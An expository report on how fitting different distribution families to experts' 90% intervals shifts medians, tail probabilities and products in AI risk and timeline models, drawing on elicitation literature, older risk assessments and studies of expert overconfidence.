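# How the choice of distribution family changes AI risk estimates built from expert intervals

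## What does an expert's 90% interval say, and what does a fitted distribution add?

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and many estimates of the harm it might do, start from ranges that experts supply. A modeller asks how long some step will take, an expert answers "90% sure it lies between 2 and 50 years", and the modeller turns the answer into a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of values. Statisticians call this elicitation. The expert's answer isn't enough to determine a distribution, so the modeller picks a standard curve, such as the bell-shaped normal or the lopsided lognormal, and adjusts it to fit the two numbers. Several curves will fit equally well, and they can give quite different probabilities for the extreme outcomes that matter most for risk.

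### Why AI models use expert judgement

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the data that AI risk models could use instead. Tests of AI systems mostly show whether a capability exists, and are a poor guide to how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records are incomplete because developers tend to publicise good results and leave out failures, and records of attacks often omit which tools the attackers had or what part AI played. Loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, has no historical analogues.

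The remaining option is to rely on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expert elicitation to fill this gap, and analysts of nuclear safety and terrorism use it too. But elicitation can't replace evidence, because experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

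In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Other modellers fix the confidence in advance, usually at 80% or 90%, and ask only for the two bounds. Both methods produce an elicited interval, which is a range plus the probability that the true value falls inside it.

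### What the two ends state

A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The median, for example, is the 50th percentile, so the true value is as likely to fall below it as above it. Modellers usually take a 90% interval of 2 to 50 years to mean that the 5th percentile is 2 years and the 95th is 50. On that reading, the expert sees a 5% chance of less than 2 years, a 90% chance of 2 to 50 years, and a 5% chance of more than 50 years.

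A 90% interval leaves 10% outside the range but doesn't specify how much falls on each side. Splitting it evenly is already an assumption, unless the modeller asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives a range of 2 to 50 years might think less than 2 years is close to impossible but more than 50 is plausible, and so put 1% below the range and 9% above it. A lognormal distribution fitted to those percentages has a median of about 15 years, compared with 10 years for an even split (both calculated here).

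Some methods remove the ambiguity by having experts give percentiles directly. In the Classical Model, a method of structured expert judgement, they give the 5th, 50th and 95th. TU Delft's *How to construct experts’ distributions* gives the example of an expert who answers 10, 40 and 65 to a question about Dutch eating habits. The expert has put a 45% chance on a value between 10 and 40, but hasn't said whether 15 is more likely than 35.

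An expert who gives only the two ends of the interval leaves more of the distribution unspecified. All of the 90% could sit close to 3 years, close to 49, or in two clumps with nothing between them, and still match the expert's answer. The 5% above 50 years is even less constrained. At 51 years it would hardly affect the average, but at a million years it would add 50,000 years to it. Infinitely many distributions fit the interval, and although most are implausible, excluding them requires some belief beyond what the expert stated.

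Plausible distributions can also fit the same answers but give different probabilities to extreme values. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagines an expert who gives a median of 0 and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) of −0.6745 and 0.6745. A normal curve matches these answers exactly, and Student t and Cauchy curves can be rescaled to match them too. All three are symmetric with a single peak, but the Student t and Cauchy curves fall away more slowly at the sides. A value above 3 has a probability of about 0.1% under the normal curve and about 7% under the Cauchy (calculated here).

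Asking for more percentiles is of limited help, because people cannot state percentiles exactly. Gosling adds the 10th and 90th percentiles, which in principle are enough to distinguish the three curves. But if the reported 10th percentile could really be anything from the 7.5th to the 12.5th, and the reported values are also slightly off, then practically any symmetric, single-peaked distribution still fits.

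### What the family adds

A distribution family is a formula for a curve, with a few numbers that can be changed to move, widen or reshape the curve within the formula's limits. Fitting a family means choosing those numbers so that the curve matches the expert's quantiles, exactly or as closely as possible. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes this practice as standard across the literature. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, object that it forces the expert's beliefs into the family's shape and does not account for the many other distributions that would have matched the same quantiles equally well.

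When a modeller has only an expert's 90% interval, the choice of distribution family determines the median, how probability is spread between the interval's ends, and how quickly it falls off beyond them. For example, if an expert gives an interval of 2 to 50 years and no middle value, a normal distribution fitted to it has a median of 26 years, while a lognormal has a median of 10.

The modeller cannot pick the right family by checking which one fits best. Most common families have two free parameters, and the interval's two quantiles are just enough to set them, so these families all fit the interval exactly. The modeller can detect a mismatch only if the expert answers further questions.

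O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes five health experts who estimated the percentage change, by 2035, in the rate of long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over. They agreed on three probabilities, which a distribution family with two parameters could match only approximately. They first rejected a Student t curve because it was symmetric and their judgements were skewed, then settled on a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%, which gave zero probability to any fall of more than 2%. The experts did not believe that a larger fall was strictly impossible, but when the facilitator pointed out what the curve implied, they decided that they could ignore the possibility.

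### Seven common families

Distribution families differ in the values they allow and in their tails, the parts of a distribution far from its centre. A tail probability is the probability that the quantity lies beyond a stated extreme value. Tails are usually compared with an exponential curve, on which the remaining probability falls by the same factor over every step of equal length, for example by half every ten years. A heavy tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which leaves appreciable probability on extreme values.

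The normal distribution is the symmetric bell curve. Its density, the height of the curve at each value $x$, is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre and $\sigma$, the standard deviation, measures the width. It permits every number, negative ones included, and its tails are light, thinner than any exponential curve. To match a 90% interval from $L$ to $U$, the modeller puts $\mu$ halfway between the ends and sets $\sigma$ to $(U-L)/3.29$. With 2 to 50 years this has an awkward result: most of the 5% that belongs below 2 years lands below zero, which makes no sense for a waiting time (calculated here).

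A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. It takes only positive values and has a heavy upper tail. The modeller fits it in the same way as the normal, but to the logarithms of the interval's two ends, so the median is the geometric mean of the ends, $\sqrt{LU}$. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* notes that this median lies to the left of the interval's midpoint. The lower half of the probability therefore covers a short range near the low end, and the upper half covers a longer one.

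The gamma distribution also permits only positive values and is skewed to the right. Its density is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\lambda x}$, where $\alpha$ sets the shape and $\lambda$ the scale. At large $x$ the exponential factor dominates, so the tail is not heavy. *Parametric continuous distributions*, from the manual for the modelling program Analytica, suggests the lognormal for a skewed quantity with a sharp lower bound of zero and no sharp upper bound, and mentions the gamma as another option. The two may well be interchangeable in the middle of the range, but the lognormal has a heavy upper tail, unlike the gamma.

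The uniform distribution has constant density $1/(b-a)$ between its limits $a$ and $b$. The log-uniform distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale. It needs positive limits, and its density between them is $1/(x\ln(b/a))$. Every doubling within the limits has the same probability, so a value between 2 and 4 years is as likely as one between 20 and 40. Both distributions assign zero probability outside their limits, so neither has a tail.

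The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, which suits probabilities and percentages. Its density is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$, and the two free numbers can make it symmetric or push it hard to either side. It has no probability outside its limits. The PERT distribution is a beta curve stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$, with a most likely value $m$ and a mean of

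$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

The PERT curve too stops dead at both ends.

Murray and colleagues use the beta for probabilities and the PERT for quantities without natural limits, partly because a bounded curve cannot produce impossible values. They mention the gamma and the lognormal as alternatives for costs, but set them aside to keep the method simple. To fit a PERT, a computer searches for limits $a$ and $b$ that make the curve agree with the expert's stated confidence, rather than using the expert's lowest and highest values as the limits. If an expert was 90% sure of a range, the curve's absolute maximum is therefore somewhere above that range, at a value the expert never named.

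A Dutch food safety office disputed limits of this sort when it reviewed three assessments of plant pests by the European Food Safety Authority. It complained that some of the fitted distributions were not bounded enough and that others were bounded too strictly. The authority quotes both complaints in its reply, *Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment*.

Software often sets the distribution family by default. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing "to" between two numbers produces a lognormal curve with those numbers as its 90% interval. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* describes an elicitation program that fits a normal or lognormal curve to answers given as counts and a beta curve to answers given as percentages. These defaults are defensible, but someone who accepts them may not notice that they have assumed a particular distribution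 shape.

### Two readings of a uniform fit

A modeller who wants a flat distribution has to decide what the ends of the interval mean. One option is to treat them as absolute limits, which gives zero probability to values below 2 years or above 50, even though the expert gave those values 10%.

The other option treats the ends of the interval as the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a normal or lognormal fit does. A uniform distribution must then extend past each end by one-eighteenth of the interval's width, so it runs from about −0.7 to 52.7 years. This keeps the 10% probability that the expert left outside the interval, but it allows some negative waiting times and puts the entire upper 5% within three years of the interval's upper end. A log-uniform distribution fitted the same way stays positive and runs from about 1.7 to 60 years (all calculated here). The uniform and log-uniform fits all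 give zero probability to an outcome of 80 years.

Software also differs in how it interprets a range. Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with ranges, treats "2 to 50" as a 90% interval if the user chooses a normal or lognormal curve, and as the full range of possible values if the user chooses a uniform one, according to its *Input Types* documentation. Switching from a lognormal to a uniform curve therefore changes both the shape of the distribution and the assumed meaning of the expert's interval, and a comparison of the results mixes the two effects. The same ambiguity arises with the triangular distribution, a straight-sided curve with a minimum, a peak and a maximum. GoldSim, a simulation program, treats the ends as absolute limits by default but lets the user enter the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, according to its *Triangular Distribution* help page.

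### From inputs to an estimate

An AI risk model usually has many uncertain inputs, which modellers commonly combine by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution, calculates the model's result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the model's output, and the share of runs in which, say, damage exceeds a billion dollars is the estimated probability of damage on that scale. If one input is the waiting time of 2 to 50 years, fitted with a lognormal curve, then about one run in twenty uses a value above 50. The expert's answer fixes how often that happens, but how far above 50 the value lies depends on the distribution family.

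## How much do the results change when the same interval is fitted in different ways?

Changing the distribution family can move the median of a 2-to-50-year forecast from 26 years to 10 and quadruple the chance that the event happens within five years. When a model multiplies several such inputs, the differences multiply too.

### Fitting a curve to two numbers

The rule for fitting a normal curve follows from writing the quantity as $\mu+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. $Z$ has a 5% chance of falling below −1.645 and a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645. If $L$ and $U$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles, then $L=\mu-1.645\sigma$ and $U=\mu+1.645\sigma$. Adding the two equations gives the centre, and subtracting them gives the width:

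$$\mu=\frac{L+U}{2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{U-L}{2\times 1.645}.$$

So the standard deviation is the interval's half-width divided by 1.645. The lognormal fit uses the logarithms of the ends:

$$\mu=\frac{\ln L+\ln U}{2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln U-\ln L}{2\times 1.645}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the logarithm of the quantity. An 80% interval needs 1.282 in place of 1.645.

*Determining distribution parameters from quantiles* (Cook, 2010) gives formulas for fitting a normal distribution to any two percentiles, including ones that leave unequal probabilities below and above the range. If the expert's values $x_1$ and $x_2$ correspond to $z_1$ and $z_2$ on the standard normal curve, then the standard deviation is $\sigma=(x_2-x_1)/(z_2-z_1)$ and the mean is $\mu=x_1-z_1\sigma$. The same algebra works for any family whose members differ only in position and width, such as the Cauchy.

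Cook also treats the Weibull, a family of positive quantities that engineers use for times to failure. Under a Weibull curve the chance of still waiting after $x$ years is $e^{-(x/\beta)^{\gamma}}$, and the shape $\gamma$ follows directly from the two percentiles $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\gamma=\frac{\ln(-\ln(1-p_2))-\ln(-\ln(1-p_1))}{\ln x_2-\ln x_1}.$$

The gamma distribution has no simple formula for the parameters that fit an interval, but the ratio of its 95th percentile to its 5th depends only on its shape parameter. As that parameter rises from zero, the ratio falls from infinity towards 1, so a computer can search for the shape that gives the expert's ratio (25, for 2 to 50 years) and then set the scale.

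### 2 to 50 years until a milestone

Suppose the 90% interval of 2 to 50 years is for the wait until some AI milestone. Its half-width is 24 years, so the normal fit has a standard deviation of 24/1.645, or 14.6 years. The lognormal fit has a median of 10 years, and both ends of the interval are a factor of 5 away from it, so $\sigma=\ln 5/1.645=0.98$.

The standard normal curve then gives the chance of arrival within five years. Under the normal fit, five years is $(5-26)/14.6=-1.44$ standard deviations from the centre, so the chance is 7.5%. Under the lognormal fit, it is $(\ln 5-\ln 10)/0.98=-0.71$ standard deviations from the centre on the log scale, so the chance is 24%.

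The table below compares six families, each with 5% of its probability below 2 years and 5% above 50 (all calculated here).

| Family | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Within 5 years | Beyond 30 years | Beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 | 26 | 7.5% | 39% | 0.00002% |
| Uniform | 26 | 26 | 11% | 43% | 0 |
| Weibull | 15.7 | 19.5 | 15% | 21% | 0.08% |
| Gamma | 14.6 | 18.8 | 16% | 19% | 0.15% |
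| Lognormal | 10 | 16.1 | 24% | 13% | 0.9% |
| Log-uniform | 10 | 16.2 | 31% | 19% | 0 |

The chance of arrival within ten years is 14% under the normal fit, 20% under the uniform, and 50% under the lognormal and log-uniform. Forecasts of 14% and 50% are very different, yet both are consistent with the interval the expert gave. People who worry about the choice of family usually focus on the last column, where the lognormal chance of waiting more than a century is about 47,000 times the normal one. But both chances are below 1%, so this difference matters less to a reader who wants to know when the milestone will arrive.

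The choice of family therefore shifts the centre and the near tail as well as the far tail, and can shift them in different directions. Compared with the normal, the lognormal makes early arrival three times as likely, a wait of more than 30 years a third as likely, and a wait of more than a century far more likely. It is hard to call either fit the cautious one without knowing which outcome the reader fears.

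The gamma, Weibull and lognormal are all right-skewed, but their medians differ by up to 5.7 years, and the lognormal puts about six times as much probability beyond a century as the gamma does.

The normal fit puts 3.7% of its probability on negative waiting times. If a modeller discards the negative draws, the chance of a wait under 2 years drops from 5% to 1.3% (calculated here), so the curve no longer matches the original interval. The modeller would have to refit the truncated curve to restore the match. The uniform fit has a milder version of the same problem, with 1.25% of its probability below zero.

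A distribution with a heavy tail can still have a narrow middle. The Cauchy curve, which Gosling matched to the same quartiles as a normal, can also match this expert's interval. It then puts 1.6% of its probability beyond 100 years, more than the lognormal does, but it also puts half between 22 and 30 years, while the middle half of the normal runs from 16 to 36 (calculated here). Because the two percentiles are fixed, a family that puts more probability far beyond 50 years must put less just past 50. The Cauchy also concentrates the middle 90% more tightly around the centre.

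Most of this disagreement comes from the width of the interval. If the expert had said 20 to 30 years, the median would be 25 under the normal and 24.5 under the lognormal, a difference few readers would care about. The chance of a wait beyond 40 years would still differ, at about 0.00004% under the normal and 0.003% under the lognormal (calculated here), so even with a narrow interval, an extreme tail is more sensitive to the choice of distribution than the centre of the forecast is.

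Treating 2 to 50 years as an 80% interval instead of a 90% interval also raises the lognormal chance of more than 100 years from 0.9% to 3.3% (calculated here). If an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the resulting error is similar in size to the difference between the gamma and lognormal fits.

### Multiplying three factors

Risk models often multiply their inputs. For instance, a model might estimate the damage from some kind of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the number of victims per attempt, and the cost per victim. Suppose a model has three independent factors, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, and an expert gives each a 90% interval of 1 to 100.

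With normal fits, each factor has a mean of 50.5 and the product has a mean of about 129,000. With lognormal fits, the product has a mean of about 18,900 and a median of 1,000. The chance that the product exceeds ten million is about one in 14,000 with lognormals. It is almost zero with normals, because the three factors would have to average more than 200, over five standard deviations above their means. It is zero with uniforms and log-uniforms, because the largest possible products are about 1.2 million and 2.2 million respectively (all calculated here).

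The normal fits also produce impossible values more often than they did with a single input. Each of the three factors has a 4.7% chance of being negative, and the product is negative when one or all three are negative, which happens in about 13% of runs (calculated here). Runs with two negative factors are also impossible, but they don't show up as negative damage because the product is positive.

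Lognormals are much easier to multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the product of independent lognormals is lognormal again. The medians multiply, and the variances of the logarithms add:

$$\sigma_{\text{product}}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2}.$$

Each factor here has $\sigma=\ln 10/1.645=1.40$, so the product has $\sigma=1.40\sqrt3=2.42$ and a 90% interval of roughly 19 to 54,000 (calculated here). Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together would instead give 1 to 1,000,000. That range is far too wide to be a 90% interval, because three independent factors all exceed their 95th percentiles only once in 8,000 runs.

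Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that a desk calculator can replace the simulation for models of this kind. The exact formula is also more reliable in the tail. A simulation with 10,000 runs has a nearly 50% chance of producing no product above ten million, and a modeller who saw none might report the probability of exceeding that value as zero. The simulated average is also unstable, because the top 5% of runs account for 78% of it (calculated here).

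The product of two uniform distributions is not uniform, even though a uniform distribution can seem the neutral choice for an expert who has given only a range. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked the members of a risk analysis mailing list about the product of two numbers, given only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied said only that the product lay between 0.06 and 0.2. Nearly a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of their solutions gave each number a uniform distribution. The resulting distribution of the product has a hump in the middle, which makes central values look much more likely than extreme ones, although nothing in the question supports that.

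Another of Ferson's examples multiplies a number between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5. If the first number is given a uniform distribution, the chance that the product is below 1 is about 15%. If the first number is actually 0.2, the chance is 50%. Ferson's objection to the uniform depends on treating probabilities as frequencies, and he concedes that someone who treats them as degrees of belief would accept it. Forecasts of a single future event can hardly be frequencies, so the objection has less force for AI timelines. Even so, the 15% comes largely from the choice of a uniform distribution and not from what anyone knew about the first number.

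### Why the heavier tail can have the lower mean

It may seem odd that the lognormal fits, which alone give ten million an appreciable chance, have a mean only about one-seventh as large as the normal fits. The explanation starts with a rule about averages. For independent factors, whatever their families, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

$$E[XYZ]=E[X]\,E[Y]\,E[Z].$$

The rule lets us look at one factor at a time. For an interval of 1 to 100, a normal factor has a mean of 50.5. A lognormal factor has a mean of $\sqrt{LU}\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is $10\times e^{0.98}$, or 26.6. Cubing these means gives 129,000 for the normal and 18,900 for the lognormal.

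The lognormal's tail raises its mean, but not enough to match the normal's, because half of the lognormal's probability is below 10. Values above 100 contribute 10.7 to the lognormal mean and 5.6 to the normal mean. Values between 1 and 100, where both distributions have 90% of their probability, contribute 15.9 to the lognormal mean and 45.5 to the normal mean (calculated here).

The term $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ in the lognormal mean grows faster and faster as the interval widens, so the lognormal fit has the higher mean once the upper end is about 9,800 times the lower. For an interval of 1 to 1,000,000, the normal mean is about 500,000 and the lognormal mean is about 6.8 million, well above the top of the expert's range (calculated here). A lognormal mean that high mostly reflects an upper tail that the expert never described, rather than the values the expert had in mind.

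For the three factors with intervals of 1 to 100, normals give higher expected damage, while lognormals give a higher chance of extreme damage. The standard deviation of the product is also higher with lognormals, at about 357,000 compared with 157,000 for normals (calculated here).

The gap between the means also compounds when factors are multiplied. For each factor with an interval of 1 to 100, the normal mean is 1.9 times the lognormal mean, so with five such factors the normal estimate of expected damage would be about 24 times the lognormal one (calculated here).

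### Dividing and adding

Models divide quantities as well as multiply them, for example when they compute a waiting time from a rate of progress. The reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal, because taking a reciprocal only reverses the sign of the logarithm.

Suppose the expert in the earlier example thinks about speed instead of years. The milestone requires a fixed amount of work, and the expert is 90% sure that the field completes between 2% and 50% of it each year. At a constant speed, this is the same as being 90% sure that the milestone will take between 2 and 50 years. A lognormal gives the same distribution of waiting times whether it is fitted to the speed or to the years, with a median of 10 years. A normal fitted to the speed has a median of 26% a year, which means a median wait of 3.8 years, while the normal fitted to the years gave a median of 26 years (calculated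 here). The choice between speed and years also changes the result for a uniform, but not for a log-uniform.

With a normal or uniform distribution, the modeller has to choose the units as well as the family, and in this example the units matter more. Dividing by a normal input is also a problem because some draws land very close to zero and produce enormous quotients of either sign. In theory the quotient has no mean, so the average of a simulation will keep jumping however many runs the modeller adds.

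The choice of family has less effect on the shape of the result when a model adds its inputs. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent inputs with finite variances approaches a normal shape, whatever their families, provided that a few inputs don't dominate. A model that adds up many short steps will therefore be less sensitive to the tails of each one. However, the mean of the sum still depends on the family. If a milestone requires three steps, one after another, and each has an interval of 2 to 50 years, the expected total is 78 years with normal fits and 48 with lognormal ones (calculated here). This gap grows as more such steps are added, even though the two curves become more similar in shape.

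### Correlated inputs

All of these products were calculated as if the inputs were independent, which is often doubtful. If there are more attacks than an expert estimated because AI turns out more capable than expected, the damage per attack may well be higher too. When inputs tend to be high together, extreme products are more likely.

For lognormals, the effect of correlation can also be calculated exactly. If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of $\rho$ and each has the same $\sigma$, the variance of the logarithm of a three-factor product is $\sigma^2(3+6\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the variance compared with independent factors. The median product stays at 1,000, but the chance of exceeding ten million rises from 0.007% to 0.36%, about fifty times as high, and the mean rises from 18,900 to 357,000. Normals with the same correlation have a mean of about 197,000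 (all calculated here). The normal fits had the higher mean when the factors were independent, but with this moderate correlation the lognormal fits do.

The product-of-means rule is guaranteed to hold when the factors are independent, but it fails here because they are not. For two factors, the mean of the product equals the product of the means plus the covariance of the factors, which measures how much they vary together. When the covariance is positive, the rule underestimates the mean of the product.

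Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, derived formulas to help analysts decide when they can safely ignore linear correlation between normal or lognormal inputs. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, compared the effect of correlation with that of the choice of family. They added, multiplied and divided pairs of variables, using every pairing of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. Including or leaving out correlations had relatively small effects overall, while changing the distributions could have large ones.

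That result is a good reason for modellers who work carefully on correlations to check the default family too, but it doesn't apply to every model. Earlier work that Bukowski and colleagues built on had found that correlation has little effect on the main part of the distribution unless the correlation and the variances are large. The three-factor example has very large variances, and its threshold of ten million is far from the main part of the distribution. Under those conditions, correlation matters a great deal even if the family stays fixed.

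A correlation coefficient doesn't fully specify how two inputs vary together. Two inputs can have zero correlation and still depend on each other, for example if both tend to be extreme at the same time but in unrelated directions. Ferson takes two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5, and standard deviations of 10% and 20% of their means. If they are independent, their product has a 6.5% chance of exceeding 14. Strong positive dependence could double that probability. If nothing is known about the dependence, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25%, even though both input distributions are known exactly. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 would not reveal the whole range, because correlation captures only one simple kind of dependence.

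Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, showed that the method used to generate correlated inputs may have a substantial effect on the results. Most simulation programs relied on one standard procedure. Haas presented alternatives based on copulas, functions that specify how variables depend on each other separately from each variable's distribution. A modeller who enters a correlation of 0.5 has therefore also chosen a shape for the dependence between the inputs, usually without noticing.

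### What older risk assessments found

In the 1990s, cheap computers made Monte Carlo simulation popular, and environmental and health risk analysts had to choose input distributions for their models of polluted soil and farm runoff. The arithmetic is the same for AI risk estimates.

*On the Effect of Probability Distributions of Input Variables* (Hamed and Bedient, 1997) reworked an assessment of the cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with benzene. It used normal, lognormal and uniform inputs to calculate the probability that the risk would exceed a threshold. The choice of distribution had a moderate effect on that probability when the threshold was the median of the original assessment, and a much greater effect when it was the 95th percentile. The ranking of inputs by their contribution to the uncertainty stayed the same whichever family was used. This suggests that the choice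 of family matters less for deciding what to investigate next than for estimating the probability of an extreme outcome.

The spread of the input also affects how much the choice of family matters. *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments* (Haas, 1997) compared the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian (another skewed family of positive quantities). The upper tails differed more when the standard deviation was larger than the mean than when it was smaller. A lognormal's standard deviation exceeds its mean when the upper end of its 90% interval is more than about 15 times the lower end. The lognormals fitted to 2 to 50 years and 1 to 100 years have standard deviations 1.3 and 2.5 times their means (calculated here), so both are in the range where the family matters more.

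Haas also found that it takes more than 200 samples to distinguish reliably between the families at these larger spreads, and recommended choosing among them with a likelihood statistic, which measures how probable each family makes the observed data. An analyst with 200 measurements of soil contamination can follow this advice, but one with only an expert's interval can't, because the common families all match the interval exactly and the statistic can't distinguish between them.

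More reassuringly, Haan, Storm and colleagues (1998) concluded in *Effect of Parameter Distributions on Uncertainty Analysis of Hydrologic Models* that good estimates of the inputs' means and variances matter more than the exact form of their distributions. They simulated a 95 mm rainstorm on a small field in Arkansas, with eight uncertain inputs and 1,500 runs per simulation. In five of the simulations, they kept the mean and standard deviation of every input the same but changed the shapes, using various mixtures of lognormal, triangular, uniform and normal distributions. The width of the 90% interval for runoff varied only from 44 to 55 mm. With the original shapes, halving the standard deviations reduced the width from 45 to 24 mm, and cutting them to a quarter reduced it to 13 mm.

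In simulations by Haan and colleagues, the width of the 90% interval for nitrogen dissolved in the runoff ranged from 7.4 to 16.3 kg per hectare, although the inputs had identical means and standard deviations. Their statistical test didn't detect a difference even here, but it is a rank test of whether one simulation tends to yield larger values than another, so it is poorly suited to finding differences in the tails. The normally distributed inputs also gave impossible negative values for the soil's capacity to retain water in 38 runs. Haan and colleagues set these to zero, and in each of those runs all 95 mm of rain ran off the field.

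A more important difference is that they held the mean and standard deviation of each input fixed, because they knew or assumed both. An expert who gives a 90% interval has fixed neither. The normal fit to 2 to 50 years has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 14.6, while the lognormal fit has a mean of 16.1, a standard deviation of 20.4 and a median of 10. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation as the normal would have a median of 22.7 years, much closer to the normal's median of 26, but its 5th percentile would be 9.6 years instead of the 2 the expert gave (all fitted values calculated here).

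If means and variances matter most, as Haan and colleagues argue, then the distribution family matters in these models largely because it determines both. So the runoff finding doesn't show that the choice of family is harmless when experts supply intervals.

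## What does research on expert judgement say about intervals and fitted curves?

The fits so far assumed that the expert's stated 90% confidence was accurate. Psychologists have tested such statements for decades by asking people for intervals around quantities whose true values the researchers know. The results are poor enough that inaccurate confidence may be a bigger problem for a modeller than the choice of distribution family.

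### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

A person's hit rate is the share of their intervals that contain the true value, so for 90% intervals it should be 90%. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviewed earlier experiments and found that hit rates for 90% intervals are typically between 30% and 60%. Most of those experiments asked students about things they had little reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant, but professionals did not do much better in their own fields. Specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals that contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. When experts and well-informed novices forecast exchange rates a day or a week ahead, both groups had hit rates between 40% and 56%.

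To compare experts and novices directly, McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it. If the same holds in AI, a researcher's interval will be better centred than a layperson's but no better calibrated.

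Auditors were an exception. In one of the reviewed studies, their 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, but the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so their expertise may not explain the result. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews evidence that experts become well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors, as expert bridge players do after every hand. Someone forecasting the arrival of transformative AI gets no feedback on that forecast until it is too late to be useful. In the survey of AI experts in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 41 of the 157 respondents claimed absolute certainty on at least one of the calibration questions about future events.

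The low hit rates in the classic experiments may partly reflect the choice of questions. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan suggests that researchers who pick questions from an almanac may favour interesting ones, whose answers are surprising. Roger Cooke's collection of expert studies is less open to this objection, because the experts were advising on real problems and the questions came from their own fields. Rongen, Nane and colleagues analysed 49 of these studies in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025), covering 530 experts, 580 calibration questions and 6,864 individual estimates.

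They report a statistical test for each expert instead of a pooled hit rate. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p=(0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s_i$ is the share of true answers that actually fell in range $i$, the mismatch is

$$I(s\,|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

With $n$ questions, the analyst compares $2nI$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability was above 5% for only 27% of the experts, so the usual 5% threshold would reject the hypothesis that each of the other 73% was well calibrated.

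This test is lenient because the studies averaged only about 12 questions each. An expert whose intervals caught the truth on only six of ten questions would score 10% and pass, if the hits and misses were each split evenly between guesses that were too high and too low. With the same hit rate and split on 20 questions, the score would be 0.6%. Both scores were calculated for this report. Not every failure is overconfidence, since experts can also fail by guessing consistently too high or too low. But Rongen and colleagues found far too many true values in the outer 5% tails and describe overconfidence as the prevailing bias. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) develops a correction for cases where they aren't.

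Part of the trouble may be that people don't distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that experts who give a 90% interval may mean little more by "90%" than "very confident". Sometimes the analysts choose the percentage. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts gave lowest and highest plausible price changes and were told that the analysts would treat these as a 90% interval.

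### Letting experts state their own confidence

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then estimate again. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Murray and colleagues follow the protocol in their AI risk models, including its four-step question, in which experts finish by stating their confidence in the interval they gave.

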